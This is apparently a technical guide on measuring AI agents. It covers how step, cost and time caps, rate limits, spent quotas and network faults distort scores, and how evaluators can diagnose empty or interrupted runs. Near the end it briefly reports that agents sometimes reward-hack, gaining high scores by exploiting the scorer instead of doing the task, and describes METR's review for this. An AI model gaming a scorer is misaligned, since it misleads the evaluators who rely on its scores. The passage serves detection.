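A dollar cap suits a customer who wants to know which agent repairs the most programs for a given sum. Kapoor and colleagues report costs alongside accuracy for this reason. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. A dollar cap is less suitable for studying what a model can do regardless of cost, because the score would change with the provider's prices even if the model stayed the same.

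### What a capped score says about ability without the cap

Let p(b) be the share of runs that solve the task within a budget b, and let h(b) be the share that the cap stops before they solve it. The remaining runs end on their own without solving the task. For a single task, Shen and colleagues define the same quantity, p(b), as the probability that a fresh run succeeds within b steps.

If the agent does not know about the cap, it behaves in the same way up to that point whether or not the cap exists. Removing the cap would leave the runs that had already ended unchanged, and only the stopped runs could improve. At worst none of them would succeed, and at best all of them would. The success rate without the cap, p(∞), therefore satisfies

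p(b) ≤ p(∞) ≤ p(b) + h(b).

The table applies this to the four agents above, each capped at 100 steps. The figures for the two coding agents are based on the assumption that every run that reached the cap failed.

| Agent | p(100) | h(100) | Possible success rate without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 68.3% | 8.2% | 68.3–76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, coding | 34.0% | 48.5% | 34.0–82.5% |
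| Kumar and colleagues' main agent, desktop | 80.3% | 1.7% | 80.3–82.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, desktop | 31.3% | 36.6% | 31.3–67.9% |

The main desktop agent's score would hardly change without the cap, so 80.3% is a good estimate of its uncapped success rate. The two coding agents are 34 points apart at 100 steps, but their ranges overlap. The larger model is very probably better without a cap too, but the capped scores alone are not enough to establish this.

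The upper end of each range is a limit, not an estimate. UI-TARS could reach 67.9% only if every stopped run went on to succeed. Kumar and colleagues found that this agent tends to fail by looping. It returns to the same screens, repeats its actions and sometimes produces identical reasoning twice in a row, so its uncapped success rate is probably much closer to the lower end.

The lower end can also be too high if the scorer grades unfinished work. Fifteen of UI-TARS's successes came from runs that were still going at the cap, and with more steps the agent might have undone its own work. If it had done so in all 15, its success rate would have fallen to 27.1%. To be safe, evaluators can count such runs as successes only in the upper end.

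"Without the cap" means that only the limit in question is removed. An agent with unlimited steps can still fill its context window or run out of time.

### When the agent knows its budget

The argument above depends on the agent behaving the same way with and without the cap. An agent that knows it has 40 turns may skip a test, choose a simpler method or submit early, so its runs don't show what it would have done with more turns.

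Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks without knowing about a 40-turn cap. It solves 50, gets 20 wrong and is stopped on 30, so its uncapped success rate lies between 50% and 80%. Say it is 70%. The evaluators then tell the agent about the cap, and it starts submitting whatever it has by the 38th turn. It now solves 54 tasks, gets 44 wrong and is stopped on only two. The same calculation gives a range of 54% to 56%, far below the true 70%.

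The cap affected many of those 44 wrong answers, but none of them counts as a cap hit. A low cap-hit rate is therefore reassuring only if the agent did not know its budget or the evaluators also tested it with a larger budget.

Limits can also cause the opposite error, a score higher than the agent would get with no limit. Without a known limit, an agent might keep editing a working program until it breaks something, but knowing the limit might lead it to submit in time.

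One good reason to tell an agent its budget is that a company may want an agent that can plan around it, as a person plans around a deadline. Inspect lets a scaffold look up how much of a limit remains, which it can then pass on to the model. The score then describes how well the agent uses a known budget. Readers need to know whether the agent had this information, because it may help an agent that plans well but lead another to give up too soon.

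### Would a larger budget help?

To judge whether a larger budget would add much, evaluators need to know how many runs were still going at the cap and whether p(b) was still rising there. Evaluators sometimes defend a cap by pointing out that most successful runs finish well before it. This is often true, but it isn't enough evidence on its own, because every success in a capped evaluation comes before the cap by definition, and easy tasks finish first.

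For the main desktop agent, the conclusion holds. It had solved 55.4% of the tasks by step 15, 77.0% by step 50 and 80.3% by step 100, so the second half of the step budget added only 3.3 points. Six failed runs reached the cap. Kumar and colleagues read them and found that four were stuck in loops, such as opening the same spreadsheet dialogue about every 15 steps, while the other two were still making progress. A larger budget could have added at most six solved tasks, and two seems more realistic.

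When this agent claimed success after more than 50 steps, it was still right 41% of the time, compared with 88% for claims within the first ten. The late steps added little to the total mainly because few runs lasted that long. A weaker agent with the same 41% accuracy on late claims but many more long runs would have gained much more from those steps.

The smaller coding model shows how different the curve can look. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if someone restarted every run after a fixed number of steps and left the new run only the rest of the 100. A restart after ten steps leaves 90, so the expected success rate is p(90). Their results therefore trace out p(b) for 33 tasks that the model sometimes solved:

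| Steps available | Share solved |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1% |
| 70 | 15% |
| 80 | 25% |
| 90 | 36% |
| 100 | 45% |

Almost half of the successes came in the last 20 steps, and the share of runs solved was still rising by about one percentage point per step when the runs reached the 100-step cap. The rise would probably have continued with more steps. These figures cover only tasks that the model solved in two to six of eight runs, so they overstate how much the cap matters for the full set. More steps would change little on tasks that the model always solves, and perhaps little on those it never solves.

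A small experiment on the same model supports this reading. The researchers resumed ten of its failed runs from various points, giving the agent a fresh 100 steps each time, and looked for the point in each run where the chance of success fell most. With the fresh steps, that point moved later in all ten runs, and in four it moved to the last step. Those four runs still had a fair chance of success when they ended, and three had ended at the cap. Ten runs are too few to say how common this is, and the researchers tried only eight continuations from each point.

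A larger budget may also fail to help because it raises the wrong limit. May and colleagues trained small models to solve tasks by writing Python code, where one piece of code can call many tools. In the main task, the agent inspects 40 to 65 items with hidden properties, then picks a valuable set under a weight limit. Some agents had learned to keep their notes in Python variables, and the researchers tested these agents in an environment that erased the variables after every turn.

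The researchers also limited the number of tool calls an agent could make per turn. These agents achieved 61% of the best possible value with up to 80 calls per turn, but only 7% with up to 25. The lower limit cut off each inspection partway through, the environment erased the notes, and the agent began again from the start of the list. It averaged 681 inspections per run, of which 96% were repeats.

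At the lower limit, 23 of the 25 runs also used up all 40 turns. An evaluator who saw only this might have raised the turn limit, but the researchers found that four times as many turns made no difference. The evaluator would then have blamed the model, although it could have done much better with more calls per turn. When the environment kept the variables, the same agent reached 66% even with 25 calls per turn. The effect of tightening the limit also appeared with two other base models, though only on this one task.

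May and colleagues define "cap-hit rate" as the share of a run's logged steps that reached the limit on calls per turn, averaged across runs. It was 71% with a limit of 25 calls and 4% with a limit of 80. Reaching that limit interrupted a piece of code but did not end the run, so these figures are not comparable with the 48.5% of runs that reached the step cap in the coding study.

They also replayed the code that agents had written under the generous limit and found that a limit of 25 would have interrupted 53% of the pieces of code in the item-selection task, 4% in a navigation task and none in a task about finding a hidden rule. The hidden-rule task allowed about 30 tests in total, but the agent never made more than 19 calls at once. Comparing the limit with the total amount of work in that task would have wrongly predicted interruptions, so evaluators have to look at how the agent divides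 the work.

More spending can even lower a score. Kapoor and colleagues found that making models generate more reasoning before they act, by raising the reasoning effort setting, reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. A model that scores no better with more reasoning on each turn might still benefit from more turns, so evaluators need to test the two separately.

The most direct test is to continue the runs that reached the cap and see how many succeed. If the agent doesn't know about the cap, evaluators can leave the other runs as they are, which keeps the cost down. Capped runs made up about 13% of the larger coding model's steps, so doubling its cap would have added at most about 13% more steps. The figure for the smaller model is 57%.

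The bill would grow faster than the number of steps, because later requests are longer. If the conversation grows steadily and there is no caching, steps 101 to 200 use about three times as many input tokens as the first 100. An evaluator who can't afford to continue every capped run can continue a random sample and use the share that succeeds to estimate where p(∞) lies within its range.

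## Rate limits, exhausted quotas and network failures

Evaluators set a run's budget but can't control when the provider refuses a request or the network fails. Some of these errors clear within seconds, while others continue until somebody adds credit or replaces an access key. A scaffold that treats them all alike either gives up on errors that would have cleared or keeps retrying ones that won't.

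### Which errors clear with waiting

A provider answers each request with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means that it accepted the request, and codes from 400 upwards report an error. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 23 kinds of failure, with the signs by which Crewroom, a desktop agent program that Joshi built, recognises each one and what it does next. Joshi's "harness" is the program around the model, so it is closer to a scaffold than to evaluation software. The table covers the failures that matter most in an evaluation:

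| Failure | Usual sign | Does waiting clear it? | What Crewroom does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rate limit | Code 429, with a wait of a minute or less | Yes | Waits the stated time, then retries |
| Spent quota | Code 429, with a reset over an hour away or a message about a daily or weekly limit | Only at the reset | Tries another account, then another model, then stops |
| Spent credit | Code 402 or a message about billing | No | Stops |
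| Bad credentials | Code 401 or 403 | No | Renews the login once, then stops |
| Overload | An "overloaded" message | Usually | Retries with growing waits, then may switch model |
| No internet connection | The request never reaches the provider | When the network returns | Retries until a deadline |
| Connection dropped during a reply | The reply breaks off | Usually | Retries a limited number of times |
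| Reply cut off at its length limit | Half a tool call | No | Asks again with more room, up to three times |

Joshi tested several of these responses using a relay that injected faults between Crewroom and a model provider. In all three runs of each test, Crewroom recovered from a 60-second rate limit in just over a minute and from a dropped connection in about five seconds or less. When the relay reported overload on every request, Crewroom gave up after about 260 seconds and 18 requests. These were one developer's tests of one program on simulated faults, so they show that such recoveries can work but not how often real runs need them.

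Evaluators can't copy everything in the last column. Switching to another model helps a person who wants an answer, but in an evaluation it would mix another model's work into the score.

The status code alone often doesn't identify the error. According to OpenAI's *Error codes*, code 429 can mean that the customer is sending requests too quickly, has no prepaid credit left, or has reached a monthly limit. A more specific label in the message, such as "credit_balance_exhausted", distinguishes these cases. OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* sends 100 requests in a loop to demonstrate a rate-limit error, but the output shown is a "RateLimitError" with a message about a spent quota. A scaffold that waits and retries after every RateLimitError would keep repeating a request that cannot succeed until someone changes the account.

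Anthropic's *Claude API errors* describes a similar overlap. The API returns code 429 both for a rate limit and for reaching the monthly spending cap of the customer's account tier. A rate-limit error includes a "retry-after" value that says how long to wait, while the spending-cap error has no such value and recurs until access resumes. Customers who reach a spending limit they set themselves usually get code 400, which normally means a badly formed request, so an engineer who sees only the code may look for a bug in the scaffold.

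Evaluators can also cause an apparent overload themselves. OpenAI returns the message "Slow Down" when a customer's traffic rises suddenly. The company asks the customer to return to the original rate, hold it for at least 15 minutes and then increase it gradually. Starting several hundred runs at once can trigger this message.

Some requests fail every time because they include something the model does not support. Kapoor and colleagues report that when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed the "stop" option, which many scaffolds relied on. Requests to Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fail if they force the model to use a tool, so a scaffold that always does this fails on its first call. Requests to Claude 5.1 and later models may also fail if the scaffold has changed an earlier part of the conversation. A scaffold that shortens its history to save space could therefore fail many steps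 into a run, and resending the same history would fail again. These are faults in the agent as tested, since the scaffold is part of the agent, but they are not evidence about the model's ability.

A reply that breaks off is harder to catch because the request appeared to succeed. Providers can stream a reply, sending it in pieces as the model writes it, and Anthropic warns that an error can occur after the success code, 200, has arrived. A complete streamed reply includes a reason for stopping. In one of Joshi's tests, Crewroom received a reply without that reason, stored it as complete and reported success.

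In an agent run, such a reply could end the attempt. For example, the connection may close after the model writes "I'll now fix the second file" but before it requests the edit. Because the reply contains no tool call, the loop would end, and the harness would record that the agent stopped voluntarily with half the repair missing.

### How a refused request becomes a zero

Consider an evaluation that runs 100 research questions in parallel, with one agent on its thirtieth model call:

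1. The provider refuses the call with code 429, because the 100 runs together have exceeded the account's limit on tokens per minute.
2. The client library, which is the provider's own code for sending requests, waits briefly and tries again. Anthropic's library does this twice by default. Both retries fail, and the library raises an exception, an error signal that stops a program unless other code catches it.
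3. The scaffold catches the exception and returns an empty answer. Its programmer added this step so that one failed call would not crash the other 99 runs.
4. The harness receives an answer in the expected format and marks the run as completed.
5. The scorer compares the empty answer with the correct one and records zero.

The record of the error disappears at step 3. The harness could have labelled the run if the scaffold had passed the exception on or returned it with the empty answer. Every part of the software worked as its programmer intended, and nobody received a warning.

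*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that deliver model replies, argues that agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench attribute all failures to the agent or the model. SWE-bench's score does treat failures this way, but the benchmark's summary lists likely infrastructure failures.

Kapoor and colleagues encountered silent rate-limit failures during their 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), according to the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They modified scaffolds to prevent silent failures. Their list of practical hurdles doesn't include how many runs were affected, so it is good evidence that the problem occurs in large evaluations, but not of how much it changes scores.

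Some of the benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, so the team ran most evaluations only once, which made such errors harder to notice. If the team had run the same task twice, a zero caused by a rate limit might have stood out next to a success.

Spending limits also restricted the size of the evaluation. At the time, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for customers in the highest spending tier, and larger evaluations needed special approval. The team estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, would cost about $20,000, or four months' allowance under the default limit. The team left this test out because of its own budget.

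Parallel runs quickly reached the rate limits of every provider, so evaluators had to run tests one after another or negotiate special access. Running tests in sequence would lose the time saved by HAL's harness, which had shortened evaluations from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel.

### How much a score can lose

Many scaffolds retry with exponential backoff, doubling the wait after each failure. If a provider blocks the account for 60 seconds and the scaffold waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, its five retries come 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the first refusal. All five fail, and the scaffold stops retrying with 29 seconds of the block remaining.

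The total wait after n retries is 2ⁿ − 1 seconds, ignoring the time the requests themselves take. A sixth retry would have come at 63 seconds and succeeded. Whether five retries are enough depends on the length of the waits, so a description of an evaluation that gives only the number of retries can mislead. It is safer to wait as long as the provider states, as Crewroom did with its 60-second limit. Many runs sharing an account also need slightly different waits, or they will all retry in the same second and exceed the limit again. OpenAI therefore recommends adding a random amount to each wait when it has not stated how long to wait.

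Running out of credit does more damage because every later task fails. If an agent that can solve 60% of tasks runs out of credit after 400 tasks of a 500-task benchmark, it has solved 240 and returns no answer for the remaining 100. Its recorded score is 240 out of 500, or 48%.

The number of points lost to the empty account depends on which tasks come last. If the agent can solve 70% of the first 400 tasks and only 20% of the last 100, its true score is still 60%, but its recorded score is 56%, a loss of 4 points. If the easy tasks come last, so that it can solve 55% of the first 400 and 80% of the last 100, its true score is also 60%, but its recorded score is 44%, a loss of 16 points.

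Even when nothing is wrong with the account, the risk of interruption adds up over hours as it does over calls. If each hour carries an independent 2% chance of an interruption that ends the run, a run of t hours survives with probability 0.98ᵗ. The table shows the effect on an agent that would solve 60% of tasks at every length:

| Length of run | Runs that survive | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
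| 1 hour | 98.0% | 58.8% |
| 4 hours | 92.2% | 55.3% |
| 8 hours | 85.1% | 51.0% |
| 16 hours | 72.4% | 43.4% |

In a chart of the last column, the agent would appear to get worse as tasks get longer, although its ability does not change. Evaluators who want to measure how performance changes with task length therefore need a lower interruption rate than those who run only short tasks, or a reliable way to resume interrupted runs.

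### Why some models lose more runs than others

Interruptions affect some models more than others, because the losses depend on who serves the model, how fast it works, whose account pays and which model the evaluators test first. If interruptions affected all models equally, they would lower every score by a similar proportion and mostly preserve the ranking.

For its newsletter, Gradient Updates, Epoch AI measured how a model's score depends on the provider, the company that runs the model. It tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs for each pairing of model and provider. When a question produced an error, Epoch retried it up to three times, then counted it as wrong if the error remained. Every model's score varied with the provider. When Epoch reached GLM-4.6 through the intermediary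 OpenRouter, rate-limit errors substantially lowered the scores of several providers. Some providers returned empty replies, and others cut replies off before Epoch's length limit.

Such errors did not cause all of the variation, because providers also differ in the settings they support. Epoch scored errors as failures here to measure the providers, but it normally resolves them before reporting its public benchmark results. Still, an agent's run would be more exposed to these errors than a GPQA question, which needs only one reply.

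Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test a new model in its first days, when its service is least stable, so a low early score may improve a month later without any change to the model.

A model can lose points for being fast as well as for being slow. Suppose a provider allows 2 million input tokens a minute and agents send 20,000 tokens with each call, so the limit is 100 calls a minute. A model that completes five calls a minute reaches the limit with 20 parallel runs, and one that completes ten calls a minute reaches it with ten. If the evaluators run 15 tasks at once, the provider refuses requests only from the faster model.

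The slower model's connection has more time to fail during each task. With the 2% hourly risk, a model that needs eight hours loses about 15% of its runs, while one that needs four hours loses about 8%. Some networks also drop connections that carry no data for a while, which is partly why Anthropic recommends streaming for long requests. Without streaming, a model that reasons for several minutes before replying may lose more connections than one that answers at once.

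The account used for an evaluation matters because rate limits usually apply to a whole organisation, so the evaluation may have to share its allowance with colleagues' unrelated work. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* says that the limits depend on the organisation's usage tier. OpenAI moves customers to higher tiers as they spend more, and its *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* says that this usually raises their rate limits. A laboratory that has long used one provider but has a new account with another may therefore see rate-limit errors only from the second provider's models.

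The order of testing can create a score gap between two equally good models. If both can solve 60% of the 500 tasks, the shared credit covers only 900 runs, and unrun tasks count as failures, testing one model after the other gives scores of 60% and 48%. If the evaluators alternate between the models instead, each attempts 450 tasks and scores 54%. Both scores are still too low, but the comparison is fair if the models cost about the same per task.

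Excluding interrupted runs, as Buchanan and colleagues did with roughly 27% of theirs, may not remove the bias. If one model's interruptions fell mostly on long, difficult tasks, its remaining tasks would be easier than the other models' tasks.

### When waiting looks like slow work

A provider's delay can also push a run past the evaluator's time limit. An agent may need 24 minutes for a task with a 30-minute limit, but spend another eight minutes waiting for rate limits to clear. The harness stops it at 30 minutes and records a timeout. The log is accurate, but a reader would probably conclude that the agent was too slow.

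Silent connections have the same effect. Some models reason for a long time before they send anything, so a silent connection may not be dead. Joshi reports that a scaffold that allows for this may wait three to five minutes before reconnecting. Six five-minute waits would use up the whole half-hour.

The working limit in UK AISI's Inspect software is meant to prevent such false timeouts by not counting most waiting time. Inspect excludes time spent on failed requests that it retries and the pauses before retries. It also excludes time spent queuing for a model connection or a sandbox, or waiting for a person or another model to approve an action. Under a 30-minute working limit, the agent in the example would use 24 minutes and finish.

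The measure is inexact. If one part of an agent is waiting for the provider while another runs a command, Inspect normally counts the time as work. It can also miss real work, because an agent program that runs inside the sandbox may start commands that Inspect cannot detect. Inspect does not count the time these commands take while a model request is waiting, so a long calculation could continue in the background without using any of the limit.

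Measured working time also depends on the provider. Inspect normally times a successful request separately from the failed attempts before it, but not for some services, including Azure AI and Amazon SageMaker. For xAI's Grok models, it measures the whole call, so retries by the client library count as working time. The same delay could therefore use up a Grok agent's working time but not a Claude agent's.

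Inspect excludes only failed requests and the listed kinds of waiting from working time, so a slow reply that arrives on the first attempt always counts in full. An agent can therefore still run out of working time because an overloaded provider is responding slowly.

The working limit can leave some time uncounted, so UK AISI advises evaluators to set an ordinary time limit as well. Its example allows 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes in total. Under those limits, a run that needs nine minutes of work but is delayed for 25 would end at the 30-minute limit. The working time in its log would be under 10 minutes, which points to delays as the cause, because an agent that was too slow would have reached the working limit.

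## How to find the cause of an empty or incomplete output

A recorded timeout may mean the agent was slow, the provider made it wait, or a tool never responded. An empty output has even more possible causes. Evaluators usually have to combine several parts of the run's record to tell an operational failure from a capability failure.

### A procedure for one run

1. Read the termination reason. If it names a limit, note which one. If it is only "completed", the scaffold may have caught an error and returned an empty answer, so keep looking.
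2. Find the last API request. Note its status code, the text of any error message, and whether the reply includes a reason for stopping. An earlier error did not end the run if later requests succeeded.
3. Compare the tokens, cost, steps and time used with every limit, including limits inside the scaffold and on the account. Treat a missing figure as missing, not as zero.
4. Read the final messages and tool results, then work backwards to the earliest event that explains the ending.
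5. Assign a cause if the evidence agrees. Otherwise mark the cause as unknown and note what is missing.

In step 4, the tool results are better evidence than the agent's own explanation. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into tools that agents reached through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. In the reasoning they examined, no agent worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. One agent, which needed a tool for the I Ching, a Chinese divination text, spent four planning rounds guessing that it had formatted its request wrongly, although the fault was permanent and no change of format would have helped.

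Labelling unexplained runs "unknown" keeps the uncertainty visible. If 80 runs fail, 12 for clearly operational reasons and six for unknown reasons, the operational share of failures is between 15% and 22.5%. Evaluators may be tempted to put every unexplained run under "infrastructure", which makes the model look better, or under "wrong answer", which is the default in many harnesses.

### Four empty outputs

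Suppose a coding evaluation allows each run $2 and 100 steps. Four runs return an empty patch and score zero. In the two long runs, each step uses 20,500 tokens and costs $0.045, as in the earlier Sonnet example without caching.

| | No tokens used | Cost at the cap | Refusal | Long work, no submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination reason | Completed | Cost limit | Completed | Completed |
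| Last API status | 429, no credit left | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Steps | 0 | 45 | 1 | 38 |
| Tokens | 0 | 922,500 | 3,100 | 779,000 |
| Cost | $0 | $2.03 | $0.01 | $1.71 |
| Final message | None | A request to run the tests | The model declines the task | The model says the repair is finished |
| Cause | Spent credit | Budget limit | The agent's decision | Unknown without the saved files |

**The run used no tokens**, so the model never replied, and its ability was not tested. The error message shows that the account was empty, so the failure was operational. If the sandbox had failed to start, there would be no API status. A code 400 for an option the model does not support would instead point to a fault in the scaffold.

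A zero in the token column can also mean that usage data is missing. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that delegate parts of a task to subagents and keep working while the results come in. It reported a run's total usage as a lower bound when the data was incomplete. If a run shows no tokens but 20 minutes of tool calls, the model must have replied, and the evaluators need to look for another cause of the empty output.

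**Cost at the cap.** If the last reply took a run's cost slightly above its $2 cap and the final message shows that the agent was still working, the budget ended the run. If the run had ended at $1.98 with a 401 error, the cause would have been the invalid access key, even though the cost was close to the cap. In either case, the earlier messages show whether the agent was making progress or repeating the same failed command.

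**Refusal.** The API worked, and the model declined the task in its only reply. Nothing outside the agent interrupted the run, so this is not an operational failure, but it also doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. Evaluators need to check that the model wrote the refusal itself, because a provider's safety classifier can also stop a run.

Tool results can show that an apparent refusal was a failed attempt. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, the I Ching agent ended by apologising that it did not have the ability to run the tools. The tool results show that it had tried to run them and that the injected fault had blocked it. A reader who saw only the apology might blame the model.

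An agent can return a blank answer because the benchmark told it to. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, tells agents to return an empty string if they cannot find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, left the answer blank even when they had found what they needed, because they were not sure it was sufficient. The scaffold gave a conflicting instruction to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were not answering, and the scorer treated the explanation as a wrong answer.

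**Long work, no submission.** The agent claims to have finished, but the harness received nothing. If the sandbox still exists, evaluators can look for the repair in its files and check whether the agent called the submission tool:

- If the agent never called the tool, it made a mistake.
- If it called the tool and the harness failed to collect the patch, the failure is operational.
- If the last reply has no reason for stopping, the connection may have closed before the agent could submit.

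If the harness has deleted the sandbox and kept only the final message, the cause may have to stay unknown.

The order of events can also help identify the cause. In one scheduling task, Zeng and colleagues saw an agent based on Qwen3.5 27B give its final answer while a subagent still held one of the two required sets of plans. This ended the run and cancelled the subagent before it could deliver the plans. The timestamps in such a log show that the agent answered before the subagent was cancelled. The last lines alone, which record a cancelled process and missing files, look like an infrastructure failure.

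### Why the termination reason needs its own field

The termination reason records why a run stopped, and the score measures the work it produced. Evaluators need both, because a run that reached its time limit may have passed the tests, and a run marked "completed" may have an empty output. They can't tell which timed-out runs passed if the harness writes "timeout" in place of a score, or which zero-scoring runs timed out if it writes only a zero.

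Evaluators have handled the two fields in different ways:

| How the run ended | Inspect | Async-RBench | MCP fault study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a time or step limit | Scored | Scored, with a separate reason | "System-level failure", counted as 0 |
| Stopped on an error | Not scored | Unscored if infrastructure prevented valid scoring, with a separate reason | "System-level failure", counted as 0 |

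According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, Inspect by default stops the whole evaluation when one run raises an error. Evaluators can choose to tolerate errors in some runs, for example up to 10%. Inspect then displays a warning and leaves the runs with errors unscored, but it still scores runs that reach a limit.

This division depends on how a run stopped, not on what caused it to stop. An agent that uses up its clock time waiting for an overloaded provider reaches a limit and gets a score, while an agent that crashes its own sandbox may raise an error and get none. If the scaffold catches a connection error and returns an empty answer, the error never reaches Inspect, and the run is scored. A score alone therefore doesn't show that the agent had a valid attempt.

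Zeng and colleagues always keep the termination reason separate from the score. A run in their benchmark can end because the main agent calls a "finish" tool, replies without calling any tool, uses up its budget of 100 replies, or reaches 2,400 seconds. They label a reply without a tool call "incomplete main-agent stop" to distinguish it from a deliberate finish. They keep runs without a score available for review. Before they attribute a failure to the model, they also check separately for faults in the scorer, such as a patch it could not apply.

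They then tested their automatic scoring on 405 randomly chosen runs. Human auditors read the task, the agent's actions, the tool outputs and the final files, and never accepted the agent's claim of success as evidence. The auditors agreed with the automatic verdict on 96.6% of the scored items, and every disagreement came from an infrastructure failure. The team then searched all its runs for the same kinds of fault. The 3.4% disagreement rate is a share of scored items, so we can't use it to work out how many runs had a wrong score. But the disagreements show that interrupted runs can end up in the results even when the harness keeps good records.

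Iannillo and colleagues used one label, "system-level failure", for a run that reached the 3,000-second time limit, ran out of turns, or stopped on a tool error that the scaffold did not handle. They tested two sizes of OpenAI's open gpt-oss model with three scaffolds. With faults switched on, the larger model failed to complete 20 of its 225 runs and the smaller model ten. The label alone doesn't show whether the larger model wasted its turns, ran slowly or hit a bug in a scaffold.

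The researchers report that 18 of the larger model's 20 failures were timeouts. Both models ran on the same desktop computer, where a larger model would normally generate text more slowly, so some of the timeouts may reflect the hardware rather than how well the model copes with faults.

The cause is harder to determine in the remaining cases. The paper describes two runs with the LangChain scaffold in which the larger model used up its turns retrying tools that had denied it access, but elsewhere it says that LangChain runs reached the time limit before they could run out of turns. A count of termination reasons for each model and scaffold would show which description is right.

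### What a language model found in 1,634 logs

Few teams can read every log by hand, but a language model can check each one against written rules. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues did this with GPT-5, using a tool called Docent. They checked 1,634 logs from the benchmarks AssistantBench, SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers). One rule covered environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser, an unavailable file or a missing software package.

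| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

The column for successful runs is essential. Another rule looked for failed tool calls, which the judge found in 97.7% of failed SciCode runs but also in every successful one, so their presence alone doesn't explain the failures. Barriers are more informative because they were more common in failed runs on all three benchmarks.

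However, the AssistantBench contrast is partly a result of the rule itself. The judge could report a barrier only if the agent had given no final answer and had neither repeated the same failed navigation nor reached the 20-step cap. In this comparison, a run counted as successful if it scored above zero, which normally requires an answer. The judge could therefore hardly ever report a barrier in a successful run, even if the agent had encountered one.

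The rule also infers a crash by elimination, so it would label a run that stopped because of a rate limit or an empty account as a crash. The 56.4% is best read as the share of failed runs that ended without an answer for some reason other than repeated navigation or the step cap. Many of those runs may have been operational failures, but we cannot tell from the figure which fault stopped them.

On SciCode, a run counted as successful if the agent solved at least one part of a task. More than a quarter of the successful runs also ran into a barrier, so agents can often work around one or make some progress before it stops them.

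We estimate that roughly 9% of CORE-Bench runs with a barrier succeeded, compared with 36% of runs without one. This estimate combines the table with other figures in the paper, which imply that about 27% of all runs succeeded. If barriers caused the whole difference, removing them would raise the overall success rate to about 36%. The gain would be smaller if difficult tasks also tend to need more files and packages, because those tasks would produce both more barriers and more failures. Some barriers may also be part of the task, since an agent that has to reproduce a paper's results may be expected to install missing packages itself.

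The judge's accuracy on barriers is uncertain. The team checked samples of its reports by hand, but for other rules:

| Benchmark | Rule checked | Reports checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Following instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Verifying results | 31 | 100% |
| TAU-bench Airline | Following instructions | 36 | 94% |

These checks covered only runs the judge had flagged, so they don't show how many cases it missed. The barrier figures could be too high or too low.

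Kapoor and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether removing an obstacle would have led to success or only to the next error. Their figures justify reading the flagged logs, but not adding points to a model's score.

### How METR checks its runs

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR first tries the agent on a small practice set and adjusts the scaffold to remove spurious failures. It then runs the agent six independent times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all.

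METR's runs take about a day in theory, but it often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole evaluation, including the review of results, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

After the runs, METR checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. It also looks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, which several reviewers then examine. METR describes this review for reward hacks but not for failed runs. If evaluators examine successes more closely than failures, they will correct more undeserved successes than undeserved failures, and the score will tend to be too low.

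Repeated runs also help with diagnosis. If an agent passes a task five times and its sixth output is empty, an interruption is a plausible cause, and the agent would probably have passed without it. If the other five runs also failed, any interruption probably made little difference to the score.

This comparison is less useful when results vary. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One more failure on a task with mixed results would not be surprising. A single outage can also affect all six runs if they are made in the same hour, so someone still needs to read the logs when all six outputs are empty.

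### Replaying a run from a saved state

A stronger test is to restore the run to the moment before the suspected fault, remove the fault and let the agent continue. To allow this, the harness must have saved the conversation, the files, any running programs and the remaining budget at that point. Because agents behave differently between attempts, evaluators have to continue the run several times from the same point. The share of continuations that pass estimates the chance that the original run would have passed without the fault.

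Continuations without the fault also need to be compared with continuations in which the fault remains. If six of eight pass without the fault and none of eight pass with it, the fault very probably caused the failure. If none pass in either condition, the agent may already have been taking an approach that would fail, or another obstacle may come later in the task.

A small number of continuations gives only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If none of eight continuations pass, the true chance could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If none of 30 pass, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

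Zeng and colleagues used this method to check that their scoring worked, not to study interruptions. They took three agents at the point just before a subagent's result arrived, and compared each agent's normal response with one the same model generated without seeing the result. They scored how well each response handled the new information from 0 to 100. The agents scored 19.2 to 39.7 with the result and 3.7 to 16.1 without it. Since both responses started from the same state, the gap is good evidence that receiving the result made the difference.

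They also ran a program that carried out a known-correct response from the same point, and it scored between 96.4 and 98.8. Evaluators could run the same check after an interruption. If a known-correct continuation fails from the saved state, something other than the agent's ability is blocking the task. The agent may have caused the problem itself, so evaluators still need to trace its source in the log.

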